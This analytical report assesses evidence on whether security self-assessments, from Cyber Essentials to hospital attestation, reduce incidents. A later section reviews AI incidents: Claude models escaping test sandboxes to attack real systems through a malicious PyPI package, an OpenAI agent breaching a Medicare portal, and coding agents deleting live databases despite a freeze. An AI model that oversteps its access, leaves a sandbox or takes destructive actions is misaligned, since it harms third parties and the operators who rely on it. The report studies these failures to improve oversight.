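A Level 1 supplier has some reason to answer carefully, because customers and former employees can read the published answers. The certificate at Level 2 is better evidence that the supplier has policies and follows them. But an auditor of a management system mainly examines how an organisation makes decisions and keeps records, so a buyer would still need test results to know whether an attacker could get a particular assistant to issue refunds.

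The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on self-assessment. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider follows "internal control", which means it examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. Biometric systems may require an outside body to take part, depending on which standards the provider applied. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may also involve an outside body. When the duties take effect, a recruitment tool could therefore carry the EU's CE mark without any outsider having tested its security.

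In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue that the Act's link to existing product laws produces risk classes that don't adequately reflect dangers specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all. They work for the German body that accredits assessors, which gives them expertise but also some interest in stricter outside checks. Their argument is still plausible, because legislators wrote the product laws with other dangers in mind. For example, a machine that might crush someone's hand can be in the highest risk class, while a machine with a model that any stranger can manipulate can be in a low one.

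### What self-assessment does better

Self-assessment has several advantages, most obviously its lower price. The department estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. A small retailer that spent the larger sum on an audit might have no money left to fix the problems it found.

Speed matters more for AI than for most software because a supplier may replace its model many times between outside assessments. The retailer's own staff can repeat the important tests on the day of each update. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports a related criticism from Davies, who said CMMC should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

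Insiders also know where to look. For example, an engineer remembers the script that copies orders to a test database every night, but an outside assessor with five days and a list of questions may never hear of it.

The strongest argument for self-assessment, though, is that people admit weaknesses more readily in a private document meant to get them fixed. If a published score decides whether the company wins a contract, engineers may answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", to avoid creating a problem for the sales team. US defence contractors scored themselves but had the incentives of an audit, which may be the worst combination. In a 2026 request for contractors' views, quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked whether self-assessments had made their security more dynamic or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

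A company can separate the two uses. The retailer might keep a frank internal assessment that lists gaps and repair dates, and give outsiders evidence for the specific answers they care about. The outside version could end up including only the good news, so a careful customer would also ask to see a few of the gaps.

### Reading a completed assessment

The most obvious warning sign is an assessment that never answers "no". It could be accurate, since a quarter of the companies in DIBCAC's assessments did meet every requirement. But those companies had known exactly what the requirements were for years, and few teams building AI systems have had that long. A column of "not applicable" answers without reasons should raise the same suspicion.

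Missing dates are another bad sign, because an undated test may describe a model that the supplier has since replaced. Missing names suggest that no one has been assigned to fix the gaps. The verbs in the evidence also matter. "We will review access regularly" and "the team is committed to secure development" describe intentions, so neither statement can be proved false today.

Asked whether it limits access to orders, the retailer could answer, "Yes. We take a layered approach to access and follow industry best practice." Or it could answer, "Partly. On 3 December we confirmed that the assistant's account can read only the logged-in customer's orders. The reporting tool can still read all of them. D. Marsh will restrict it by 15 January." The second answer is much better evidence of a working security programme, even though it admits a failure.

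Spot checks can test the rest. Suppose the director receives 60 "yes" answers, of which 12 are wrong. If the director picks five at random and asks for the evidence, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is about 69%. With ten, it is about 91%. The director should choose which answers to check after the team has submitted the assessment, so that the team can't prepare only those.

If three of the 60 answers were wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of them only 43% of the time. Random checks are good at catching a habit of answering too generously, but they are likely to miss a single serious error. The director should always ask for evidence on the few answers that could do the most harm if wrong, which for the retailer are those about order access and refund limits, and use random checks for the rest. If any answer turns out to be wrong, the team should recheck every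 answer from the same person before the director signs.

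## Whether self-assessment reduces incidents in ordinary cybersecurity

An accurate assessment can still fail to prevent attacks, for example if it covers the wrong things or nobody fixes the gaps it finds. To measure whether assessments prevent attacks, researchers need several years of records from many organisations and a count of the harm. AI security frameworks are too new to have such data. Ordinary security checklists are older, and insurers, governments and academics have compared some of them with insurance claims and data breaches. Much of an AI system is ordinary software, so these results are a reasonable starting point.

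### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

The UK launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that a forerunner of the NCSC had investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. The scheme still covers those five: firewalls, secure configuration (which includes changing default passwords), control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates.

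At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, an organisation assesses itself by completing an online questionnaire about its systems. A board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the systems.

The government's main evidence for the scheme comes from insurance. A UK organisation with a turnover under £20 million that certifies its whole organisation can get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim, and the agency's review for 2023 put the reduction at 80%. According to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, the 80% figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. By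 November 2024 the reduction had reached 92%, a figure Anne W attributes to the provider of the free insurance.

Claims involve real losses, so they are better evidence than opinions. But none of these three publications gives the number of claims or policyholders, and a few claims could change the percentages substantially. If 10,000 uncertified policyholders made 25 claims and 10,000 certified ones made 2, the reduction would be 92%. Three more claims from the certified group would lower it to 80%.

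The rise from 60% to 92% is also hard to explain. Certified firms went from making 40% as many claims as other firms to making 8% as many, although Anne W says the basic set of controls has not changed. The 60% figure covers only small and medium-sized firms, which may account for some of the difference. Chance or a change in who held the policy seems a more likely explanation than a fivefold improvement in the same five controls.

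Claims also undercount incidents. Assured (2025) reports the government's finding that insured organisations rarely claim even when eligible. Some certified organisations told DSIT that they already had larger policies elsewhere, and a claim on one of those might not appear in the free insurer's data.

The 92% figure still has some value, but ministers have put too much weight on it. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an anniversary speech, Clark said that the government had always believed in the scheme's benefits and "can now prove" them. A year later, a member of parliament asked how many organisations that reported cyber incidents had already joined the scheme. Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that the government knew which organisations had certificates but held no data on whether they had reported an incident, and then cited the 92% figure.

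### How selection can imitate an effect

The larger problem with the insurance figures is selection, meaning that the firms that choose to certify may differ from the rest. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 5% chance. Among certified firms 80% are careful, and among uncertified firms 20% are. Suppose also that the certificate has no effect whatsoever. The yearly claim rates are then

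- certified firms: (0.80 × 1%) + (0.20 × 5%) = 1.8%
- uncertified firms: (0.20 × 1%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 4.2%.

Certified firms make 57% fewer claims (1 − (1.8 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 0.57). An insurer could sensibly offer them a discount, because the certificate helps to identify careful customers. But claims would not fall if a government made every firm get certified.

With the same invented mix of firms, we can work backwards from the published figures. For a reduction of 80%, for instance, the certified firms' claim rate would have to be a fifth of 4.2%, or 0.84%. Selection alone brings it down to 1.8%, so the certificate itself would have to cut the rate from 1.8% to 0.84%, or by 53%.

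| Published reduction in claims | Reduction the certificate itself would have to cause |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 92% | 81% |

With this mix, selection would account for almost all of the earliest figure, and a real effect would account for most of the latest. Nobody knows the true mix. But at these claim rates, selection alone could produce a reduction of at most 80%, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. For selection alone to produce 92%, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That seems high, so the scheme probably prevents some losses, provided the 92% is accurate and certified and uncertified firms are equally likely to claim when they have a loss.

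The real data show signs of selection. The Record reported in 2024 that fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, so certified organisations are an unusual group. When DSIT's researchers asked certified organisations how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are right, the certificate changed little, but DSIT suspects that some organisations overestimate what they would have done.

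Other evidence suggests that selection is weaker than in the example. Only 16% of users gave better security as their main reason for first certifying, while 35% did so because a contract required it. A careless firm that wants a government contract has the same reason to apply as a careful one.

Firm size also complicates the comparison. According to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 were equivalent in number to about 52% of the UK's large employers but only 1.4% of its smallest ones. Large firms can afford security staff, but they also have more systems to attack. The turnover limit on the free insurance removes most large firms from the claims data, but the data still include both firms with two employees and firms with a hundred.

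One way to avoid selection bias is to look at organisations that were required to certify. The wealth management firm St. James's Place began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms in 2023, and its head of cyber security said that incidents had since fallen by around 80%, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Because the whole network had to certify, the fall can't be explained by careful partners volunteering.

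The fall in the partners' incidents could partly reflect a general decline. Insurance Times' *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year* reports that UK cyber claims fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2024. If the partners' incidents would have fallen by a fifth without the rule, 100 incidents would have become 80, and the actual 20 would still be 75% fewer. However, companies often impose such a rule after a bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway, and they often make other improvements at the same time. The rule also involved the independently tested version of the scheme, so the result is weak evidence for self-assessment alone.

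### What certified organisations report

DSIT's evaluation is the most thorough official study of the scheme. In late 2023 its researchers surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Because attacks can be rare and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them, the researchers decided not to measure the scheme's effect on successful attacks, and most of the results are therefore opinions.

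Among organisations with current or lapsed certificates, 82% were confident that the controls gave them more protection against common threats, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

Such confidence proves little, because it was also common among organisations that had never certified. While 97% of certified organisations were confident that they had protection against a common, unsophisticated attack, so were 92% of never-certified organisations, and the never-certified group was more likely to say "very confident". Yet 72% of the never-certified organisations used no security scheme or standard. The never-certified group also rated its concern about falling victim to an attack in the next year at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the certified group.

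DSIT attributes this to overconfidence among organisations that had never tested their security. The interviews support that explanation. About half of the 33 certified organisations interviewed said the process revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The owner of one very small business, a mechanical engineer who had set up the security alone and "thought I was doing quite well", found gaps in it with the help of a local specialist. A large company learned that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been monitoring.

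These cases are more persuasive than the percentages because they show how a self-assessment could reduce incidents. Somebody has to answer a question about every machine, finds that some machines have no owner, and replaces those machines. But two of the interviewed organisations saw the self-assessment as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts, and it is hard to see how such an exercise could have made them safer.

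The survey's sampling also favours the scheme. Its researchers sent the questionnaire to certified organisations mostly through the bodies that had certified them, so they don't know how many received it, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply. They telephoned 8,845 organisations for the comparison group, and 6% responded. They didn't match the two groups in detail, so differences between them may have nothing to do with certification.

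The survey's closest measure of incidents was a question about suppliers. Among certified organisations, 8% had noticed fewer cyber incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 35% had noticed no reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day DSIT published these results, Clark said in the anniversary speech that organisations that require certificates from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The survey gives this claim little support, but doesn't refute it, because only about 16% of the certified organisations required their suppliers to hold a certificate, and the rest had less reason to expect a change.

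Counting reported incidents can make a useful scheme look harmful. DSIT cites an earlier survey in which 50% of certified organisations said that someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never certified. The certified organisations may attract more attacks, or they may notice more of them. If a firm halves the number of successful attacks but detects twice the share of them, it will report the same number as before.

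The evaluation also found that, of 53 organisations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 55%. A company can have an approved process for managing risk and still be slow to install updates, so a buyer who receives an ISO 27001 certificate should ask about the basic controls separately. DSIT's figure measures controls rather than breaches, so it can't show whether the standard reduces incidents.

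### Testing the controls on paper

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examines whether the five Cyber Essentials controls would stop known attacks if an organisation applied them properly. The team randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software vulnerabilities in a public database for the two years before 2015. They then studied the networks of four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They checked whether each vulnerability applied to each firm's hardware, software and working practices. Two researchers then judged independently whether the controls would mitigate it.

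Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of them (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and failed to mitigate 2 (1.5%). Full and partial mitigation together make up 98.5%. DSIT's evaluation includes this breakdown, but its executive summary gives only a 99% figure from the same team's earlier report and doesn't separate full from partial mitigation.

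In 38 of the 40 cases where the controls partly dealt with a vulnerability, the firm would be safe only after the software's maker released a fix and the firm installed it. Until then, an attacker could get in and the firm could do little except wait. A more cautious summary would be that the controls fully dealt with about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities.

The researchers did not attack the firms or count incidents before and after certification, so this is not a field result. They assumed nearly perfect use of the controls, including the installation of every update on time, and excluded targeted attacks, malicious insiders and tricks such as phishing. They also gave every vulnerability equal weight, whereas attackers choose the ones worth their effort. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites research showing that only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever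 exploited. At that rate, attackers would use about 7 of the 137. If most of those 7 were among the 42 that the controls don't fully mitigate, the protection in practice would be far lower than 98.5%.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied real breaches in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*. A security services company gave them confidential reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. The researchers drew each incident as a tree of events, with the final damage at the top and its causes below, and marked every point where a control would have blocked the attacker. In one ransomware case, secure configuration would have stopped the attacker from running malicious commands, and a firewall could have blocked a later incoming remote connection.

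They concluded that the five Cyber Essentials controls can stop most attacks in the initial phase. If an attacker gets further, organisations often need measures that the scheme leaves out, such as backups, logging, monitoring and staff training. Security updates mattered less than in the earlier study, perhaps because so many of the 45 incidents began with phishing.

This kind of analysis tends to overstate how much barriers would have helped, because it is easy to see where a barrier belonged once the attacker's route is known. The sample also contains only breaches, so it can't show how often firms with the same controls avoided harm. But real attackers chose these routes, so the study is a better guide to what a checklist should contain. It suggests that a checklist should cover more than prevention. The retailer would need the questions about logs, shutdown and recovery even if its answers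 about access were perfect.

The dissertation *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile compromises at UK organisations that held Cyber Essentials certificates at the time. These cases show that a certificate does not guarantee safety, but they are little evidence of whether it helps. If 46,000 organisations held certificates and 1% of them had a serious incident each year, there would be 460 such cases annually, even if the rate without certificates were several times higher.

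### Which controls go with fewer claims

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, of how individual security controls in real organisations relate to outcomes such as infections, ransomware attacks and insurance claims. The studies measured different things in different ways, so they compared the ranking of controls within each study instead of averaging the results.

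An organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to attack, was the strongest predictor of incidents. Part of the attack surface comes from the organisation's size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. In another study, revenue was the most important predictor of insurance claims. A company can reduce the rest through hardening, which means closing network ports it doesn't need, removing unused software and switching off risky services.

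The speed of installing security updates came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. The large company that discovered its 500 ageing machines had therefore found a problem linked to more insurance claims.

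The study most relevant to self-assessment, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. For each control, Marsh divided the probability of a claim among customers who answered "no" by the probability among those who answered "yes". The right-hand column converts some of these ratios into percentages.

| Control | Ratio | Fewer claims among those answering "yes" |
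|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Strict control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

So organisations' answers about themselves contain useful information. If customers had answered at random, the ratios would all be close to 1.

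However, the ratios don't isolate the effect of each control, because Marsh tested each one separately and a company that hardens its systems probably also trains its staff and monitors its devices. If the six effects were real and independent, a company with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to claim than a company with none (the product of the ratios), which is hard to believe. Much of the 5.58 ratio probably reflects good overall security management.

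Multi-factor authentication had the smallest ratio of the eleven controls that Marsh tested, even though studies of individual accounts found that it prevented 99% of compromises at Microsoft and that one form of it stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks at Google. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose some of the benefit when they introduce it unevenly.

A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a company has 100 accounts, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one of them. Without multi-factor authentication, the chance of losing at least one account is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If multi-factor authentication stops 99% of attacks and every account has it, the chance falls to about 1%. If only half of the accounts have it, the chance is still about 40%, which is 37% lower than with none and close to the reduction Marsh found. A company could answer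 "yes" to a question about multi-factor authentication with either half or all of its accounts covered.

Other explanations are possible. Marsh's customers may be large companies that face more skilled attackers, some of whom can get past weaker forms of the control. Companies that use the control may also differ in other ways from those that don't. In one study of ransomware, 69% of victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help anyone rebuild a locked server, so the difference probably comes from something else the better-run companies did.

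Another study in the review comes closer to testing a whole checklist. Gandal and colleagues (2023) surveyed Israeli firms about their controls and the attacks they had suffered in the past year. Six easy controls, including strong passwords, up-to-date systems and encryption, were associated with a drop in the share of firms reporting attacks from 80% to 42%. The firms reported both their controls and their attacks, so those that exaggerated their controls may also have understated their attacks.

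Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They therefore think that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and that governments should instead help organisations to maintain their systems, for example by publishing lists of the vulnerabilities that attackers currently use. The evidence fits their conclusion about implementation well, but their conclusion about rules goes further than the evidence, because few of the studies tested a requirement. Rules can also govern implementation, for example by requiring firms to install critical updates within 14 days, and several certified organisations told DSIT that such a deadline had changed how they worked.

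Woods and Seymour acknowledge several weaknesses in their review. Few of the 18 studies were designed to test causes, and none was a randomised trial, so the correlations they report may be misleading. Banks, for instance, suffer many attacks despite strong controls, because criminals prefer to attack banks. Researchers have mostly studied what they can scan from the internet, so the lack of results for internal controls such as backups doesn't mean that those controls are useless. The industry studies had no academic peer review, and companies rarely publish evidence that their own product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top two measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. But insurers and rating companies do sell scans of internet-facing systems, so they have some interest in finding that what they scan matters.

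### Hospitals that attested to their own security

The best-designed study of self-assessment itself comes from US hospitals. Under a government programme to encourage electronic health records, healthcare providers attested that they had reached "meaningful use" of the records, which included protecting them. SOAPware's *Protect Electronic Health Information* reproduces the security question for individual practitioners, who had to answer "yes" to having carried out or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they had identified. This is about as close as ordinary cybersecurity comes to the assessments in AI frameworks.

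*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examined whether attestation changed the number of data breaches at hospitals. It matched hospitals that attested with others that had seemed about equally likely to do so, then compared the change in breaches in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that breaches fell from 10 to 6 per 100 hospitals among those that attested, and from 10 to 8 among the rest. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of 4 to attestation. Difference-in-differences subtracts the drop of 2 that occurred without attestation, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer breaches per 100 hospitals. This method removes the effect of stable differences between the groups, such as better security staff in one of them. It can still mislead if the attesting hospitals were already improving faster.

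Hospitals that attested to the first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but didn't continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The pattern makes sense if attestation led hospitals to do some overdue work. Installing overdue updates keeps outsiders out immediately, but a hospital can clear that backlog only once. The early rise in accidents may have come from staff learning a new records system, or from hospitals noticing mistakes they previously missed. A form covering updates and risk analysis gives little protection against an employee who is allowed to read the records and decides to sell them. However, the programme promoted electronic records and security together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the security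 question.

Self-assessment may help less in organisations that are already well run. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that in those with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. Such hospitals may already have been doing most of what the rules required. The study measured perceived compliance, though, which can differ a good deal from what an auditor would find, as with the US defence contractors' scores.

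### A fair reading and a better test

These studies have different faults, so their partial agreement is some evidence of a benefit. The insurance comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of certification, because careful firms choose to certify. Counts of reported incidents may understate it, because certified firms notice more incidents. The tests on paper assume that everyone uses the controls properly. The hospital study handles selection best, and it found a benefit, but only for some kinds of breach.

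An organisation that removes what it doesn't need and installs updates quickly will probably have fewer incidents. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that self-assessment itself reduces incidents. Self-assessment seems to help when it makes an organisation do that work sooner than it otherwise would, and the benefit is likely to be largest for organisations that have never properly examined their security. No published percentage, including the 92%, reliably estimates the size of this benefit.

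A self-assessment can prevent attacks only if it leads to changes in the systems, so an organisation can check whether its own could help by recording those changes. The retailer could record what each round led to, such as switching off two forgotten servers, removing one unnecessary permission and cutting the average delay for critical updates from 30 days to 9. If three rounds in a row change nothing, either its security is excellent or its staff are copying last year's answers, and a short outside test would help show which.

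A government could test whether certification reduces incidents by running a randomized trial. It could offer free certification this year to a random half of the firms that want it, make the other half wait, and compare their incidents. Both groups would have the same mix of careful and careless firms, apart from chance. If 4.2% of uncertified firms had an incident each year and certification halved that, about 1,100 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the firms offered certification got certified, the trial would need about 5,000 in each group. The UK issues more than 46,000 certificates a year, so either size would be feasible. The researchers would have to look for incidents in the same way in both groups, for example by scanning every firm's systems and checking its payment records. Otherwise, certified firms would notice more of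 their own incidents, which would bias the comparison.

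## What AI security incidents show about the checklists

The best evidence on whether AI security checklists work would be a comparison of incidents in systems that went through one and in similar systems that didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A single-query search for studies of incident rates in assessed and unassessed AI systems, or in the same systems before and after an assessment, found none. The search could easily have missed a small study, but a large positive result would be hard to miss because every publisher of a framework would have a reason to cite it.

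Most research that connects incidents with assessments doesn't set out to test whether assessments prevent incidents. For example, *RiskLens* (2026) matches the description of a new product against descriptions of past incidents and recommends cases that may inform the product's risk assessment, which might improve the assessment. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reviewed 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and found that all fitted its categories. That is mildly reassuring about the list, but an investigator can classify an incident as "supply chain" afterwards even if using the list beforehand wouldn't have prevented it.

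Three questions apply to each of the five cases below: did an existing requirement cover the failure, is the organisation known to have answered it, and would a truthful answer have exposed the fault? No completed checklist for any of the five systems appears to be public.

### The test environments that were not sealed

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python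 software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

ETSI and Microsoft both have rules on separating development environments from other systems. These rules mainly protect the developer's own data, whereas here the outside world needed protection from the test. Still, a careful assessor would probably have asked whether the environment was sealed, and the prompt shows that the answer would have been yes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the misconfiguration, so both could have given that wrong answer in good faith.

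Trying to open an outside website from inside the environment would have exposed the fault in minutes. Reading transcripts would have worked much less well, because Anthropic's first review found only six runs out of 141,006 in which a model had attacked a real organisation. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The review also missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Models had therefore been getting out of these exercises for about six months before anyone noticed.

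Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But isolation isn't always intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. There, the assessor would have had to ask what the model could do with the access it was meant to have, because a question about isolation would not have helped.

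### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

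The closest requirement is ETSI's on logging. OpenAI evidently logged its agents' actions, since it could reconstruct the breach months later, and it could truthfully have said so. But a truthful answer about whether anyone checked those logs while the agents were running would probably have exposed the problem.

The delay in telling the victim is harder to match to a requirement. The frameworks are mostly about attacks on an AI system, and their incident plans cover the organisation and its users. In this case and in Anthropic's, the AI system was the attacker and the victims were third parties. A team that lists its own assets, as the frameworks recommend, would not include another country's health portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and admits that it should have handled its response better.

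The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had designed and tested its incident processes well for malicious attacks, but not for novel incidents of this kind. An official asked whether the incident plan had been tested could have truthfully said yes, despite this gap.

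### Two deleted databases and a recovery tool

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reports the founder's account in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

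The agent had found an access key on the user's machine that opened everything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Railway also offered narrower keys. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts that its process for creating keys didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route led to a key with more access than the job needed. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway kept separate copies off site and restored the data from them.

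ETSI's rule on permissions and NIST's entry on least privilege both cover this. But the founder, Jeremy Crane, told ABC News "I thought we were protected", and if asked, he would probably have said in good faith that the company limited access. A list of every key and what it could delete would have shown that it did not. The retailer could ask its engineers what the most powerful key on any of their laptops could destroy, and whether the backups would survive.

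Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a similar accident. A Replit coding agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them, so the freeze was apparently an instruction and not a technical barrier. A truthful answer to "Can the agent write to the live database?" would have revealed this.

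In Meta's case, attackers used an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts to send password reset links to unverified email addresses, according to The Decoder. The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) reports that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek notes that the true number could be smaller, because some people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners.

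*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes a letter in which Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug. If Meta is right, the chatbot might have passed a test of its resistance to manipulation, and an assessor who looked only at the language model would have missed the fault. Meta's engineers may well have believed that the system checked each address. A tester who asked for a reset link to be sent to a newly created address would probably have discovered on the first attempt that it did not.

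The table lists the five cases. The second column gives the closest requirement in the frameworks, and the last column is a judgement made for this report.

| Incident | Closest existing requirement | Known answer | Would a truthful answer have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models attack real organisations | Separate development environments from other systems | No checklist, but the prompts said there was no internet access | No, because both companies believed the environment was sealed |
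| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | Log the system's actions (required) and analyse the logs (recommended) | Not public | Not for logging, but probably for analysis during the run |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | Give the system only the permissions it needs | Not public | Only if someone listed what each key could do |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Keep development accounts away from live data | Not public | Yes |
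| Attackers take over Instagram accounts | Test security before release | Not public | Probably not without a test of the whole recovery process |

In most of these cases, the frameworks had covered the subject, and an organization could still have honestly answered "yes" to the checklist question. This was true of EchoLeak, since Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions. These incidents therefore support asking for test results more than they support adding questions.

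### Hindsight

The table makes the checklists look more useful than they would have been before the incidents. ETSI's standard has 72 provisions, and it is easy to pick the relevant one after reading how a database was deleted. Before April, an engineer at PocketOS who set aside four hours for the whole standard would have had a little over three minutes for each provision, with no sign that the one on permissions mattered most. Hindsight also makes the questions more specific. "Do you limit permissions?" becomes "Could an agent find a key on a laptop that deletes everything?", which few people would have thought to ask beforehand.

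The cases are also all failures. Many companies may have found and replaced a key with more access than it needed during a self-assessment, but those fixes would not have made the news.

A fairer exercise would give assessors descriptions of 40 systems as they stood at the start of a year, without revealing which 20 later had an incident. If the assessors found a serious gap in 18 of those 20 but also in 17 of the other 20, the checklist would be almost useless for predicting incidents, because it would flag nearly every system.

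### What the surveys can support

The most quoted figures come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly one in five had a breach involving an attack on its AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data.

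These numbers seem to show a very large benefit. One in five of 602 is about 120 organisations, and if 92% of them lacked proper controls, about 10 had them. About 241 organisations in the whole sample reported using controls. So an AI-related breach affected

- 10 of the 241 organisations with access controls, or 4%
- 110 of the 361 without them, or 30%.

Access controls appear to go with 86% fewer AI-related breaches, but the two percentages behind that figure probably measure different things. The 92% lacked *proper* controls, while ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes the 40% as using access controls "at all". An organisation that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. If 40 of the 120 breached organisations had some access controls but judged them inadequate afterwards, the breach rates would be 50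 in 241 (21%) with controls and 70 in 361 (19%) without, which would show no benefit from controls.

The sample also leaves out every organisation that avoided a breach, including any whose controls prevented one. IBM sells security products and advertises some of them on the same page.

The previous edition had similar results from even fewer cases. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that 13% of 600 organisations, or 78, had AI-related breaches. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 97% of such organisations lacked proper access controls, which leaves about two that had them, too few to show how well the controls work.

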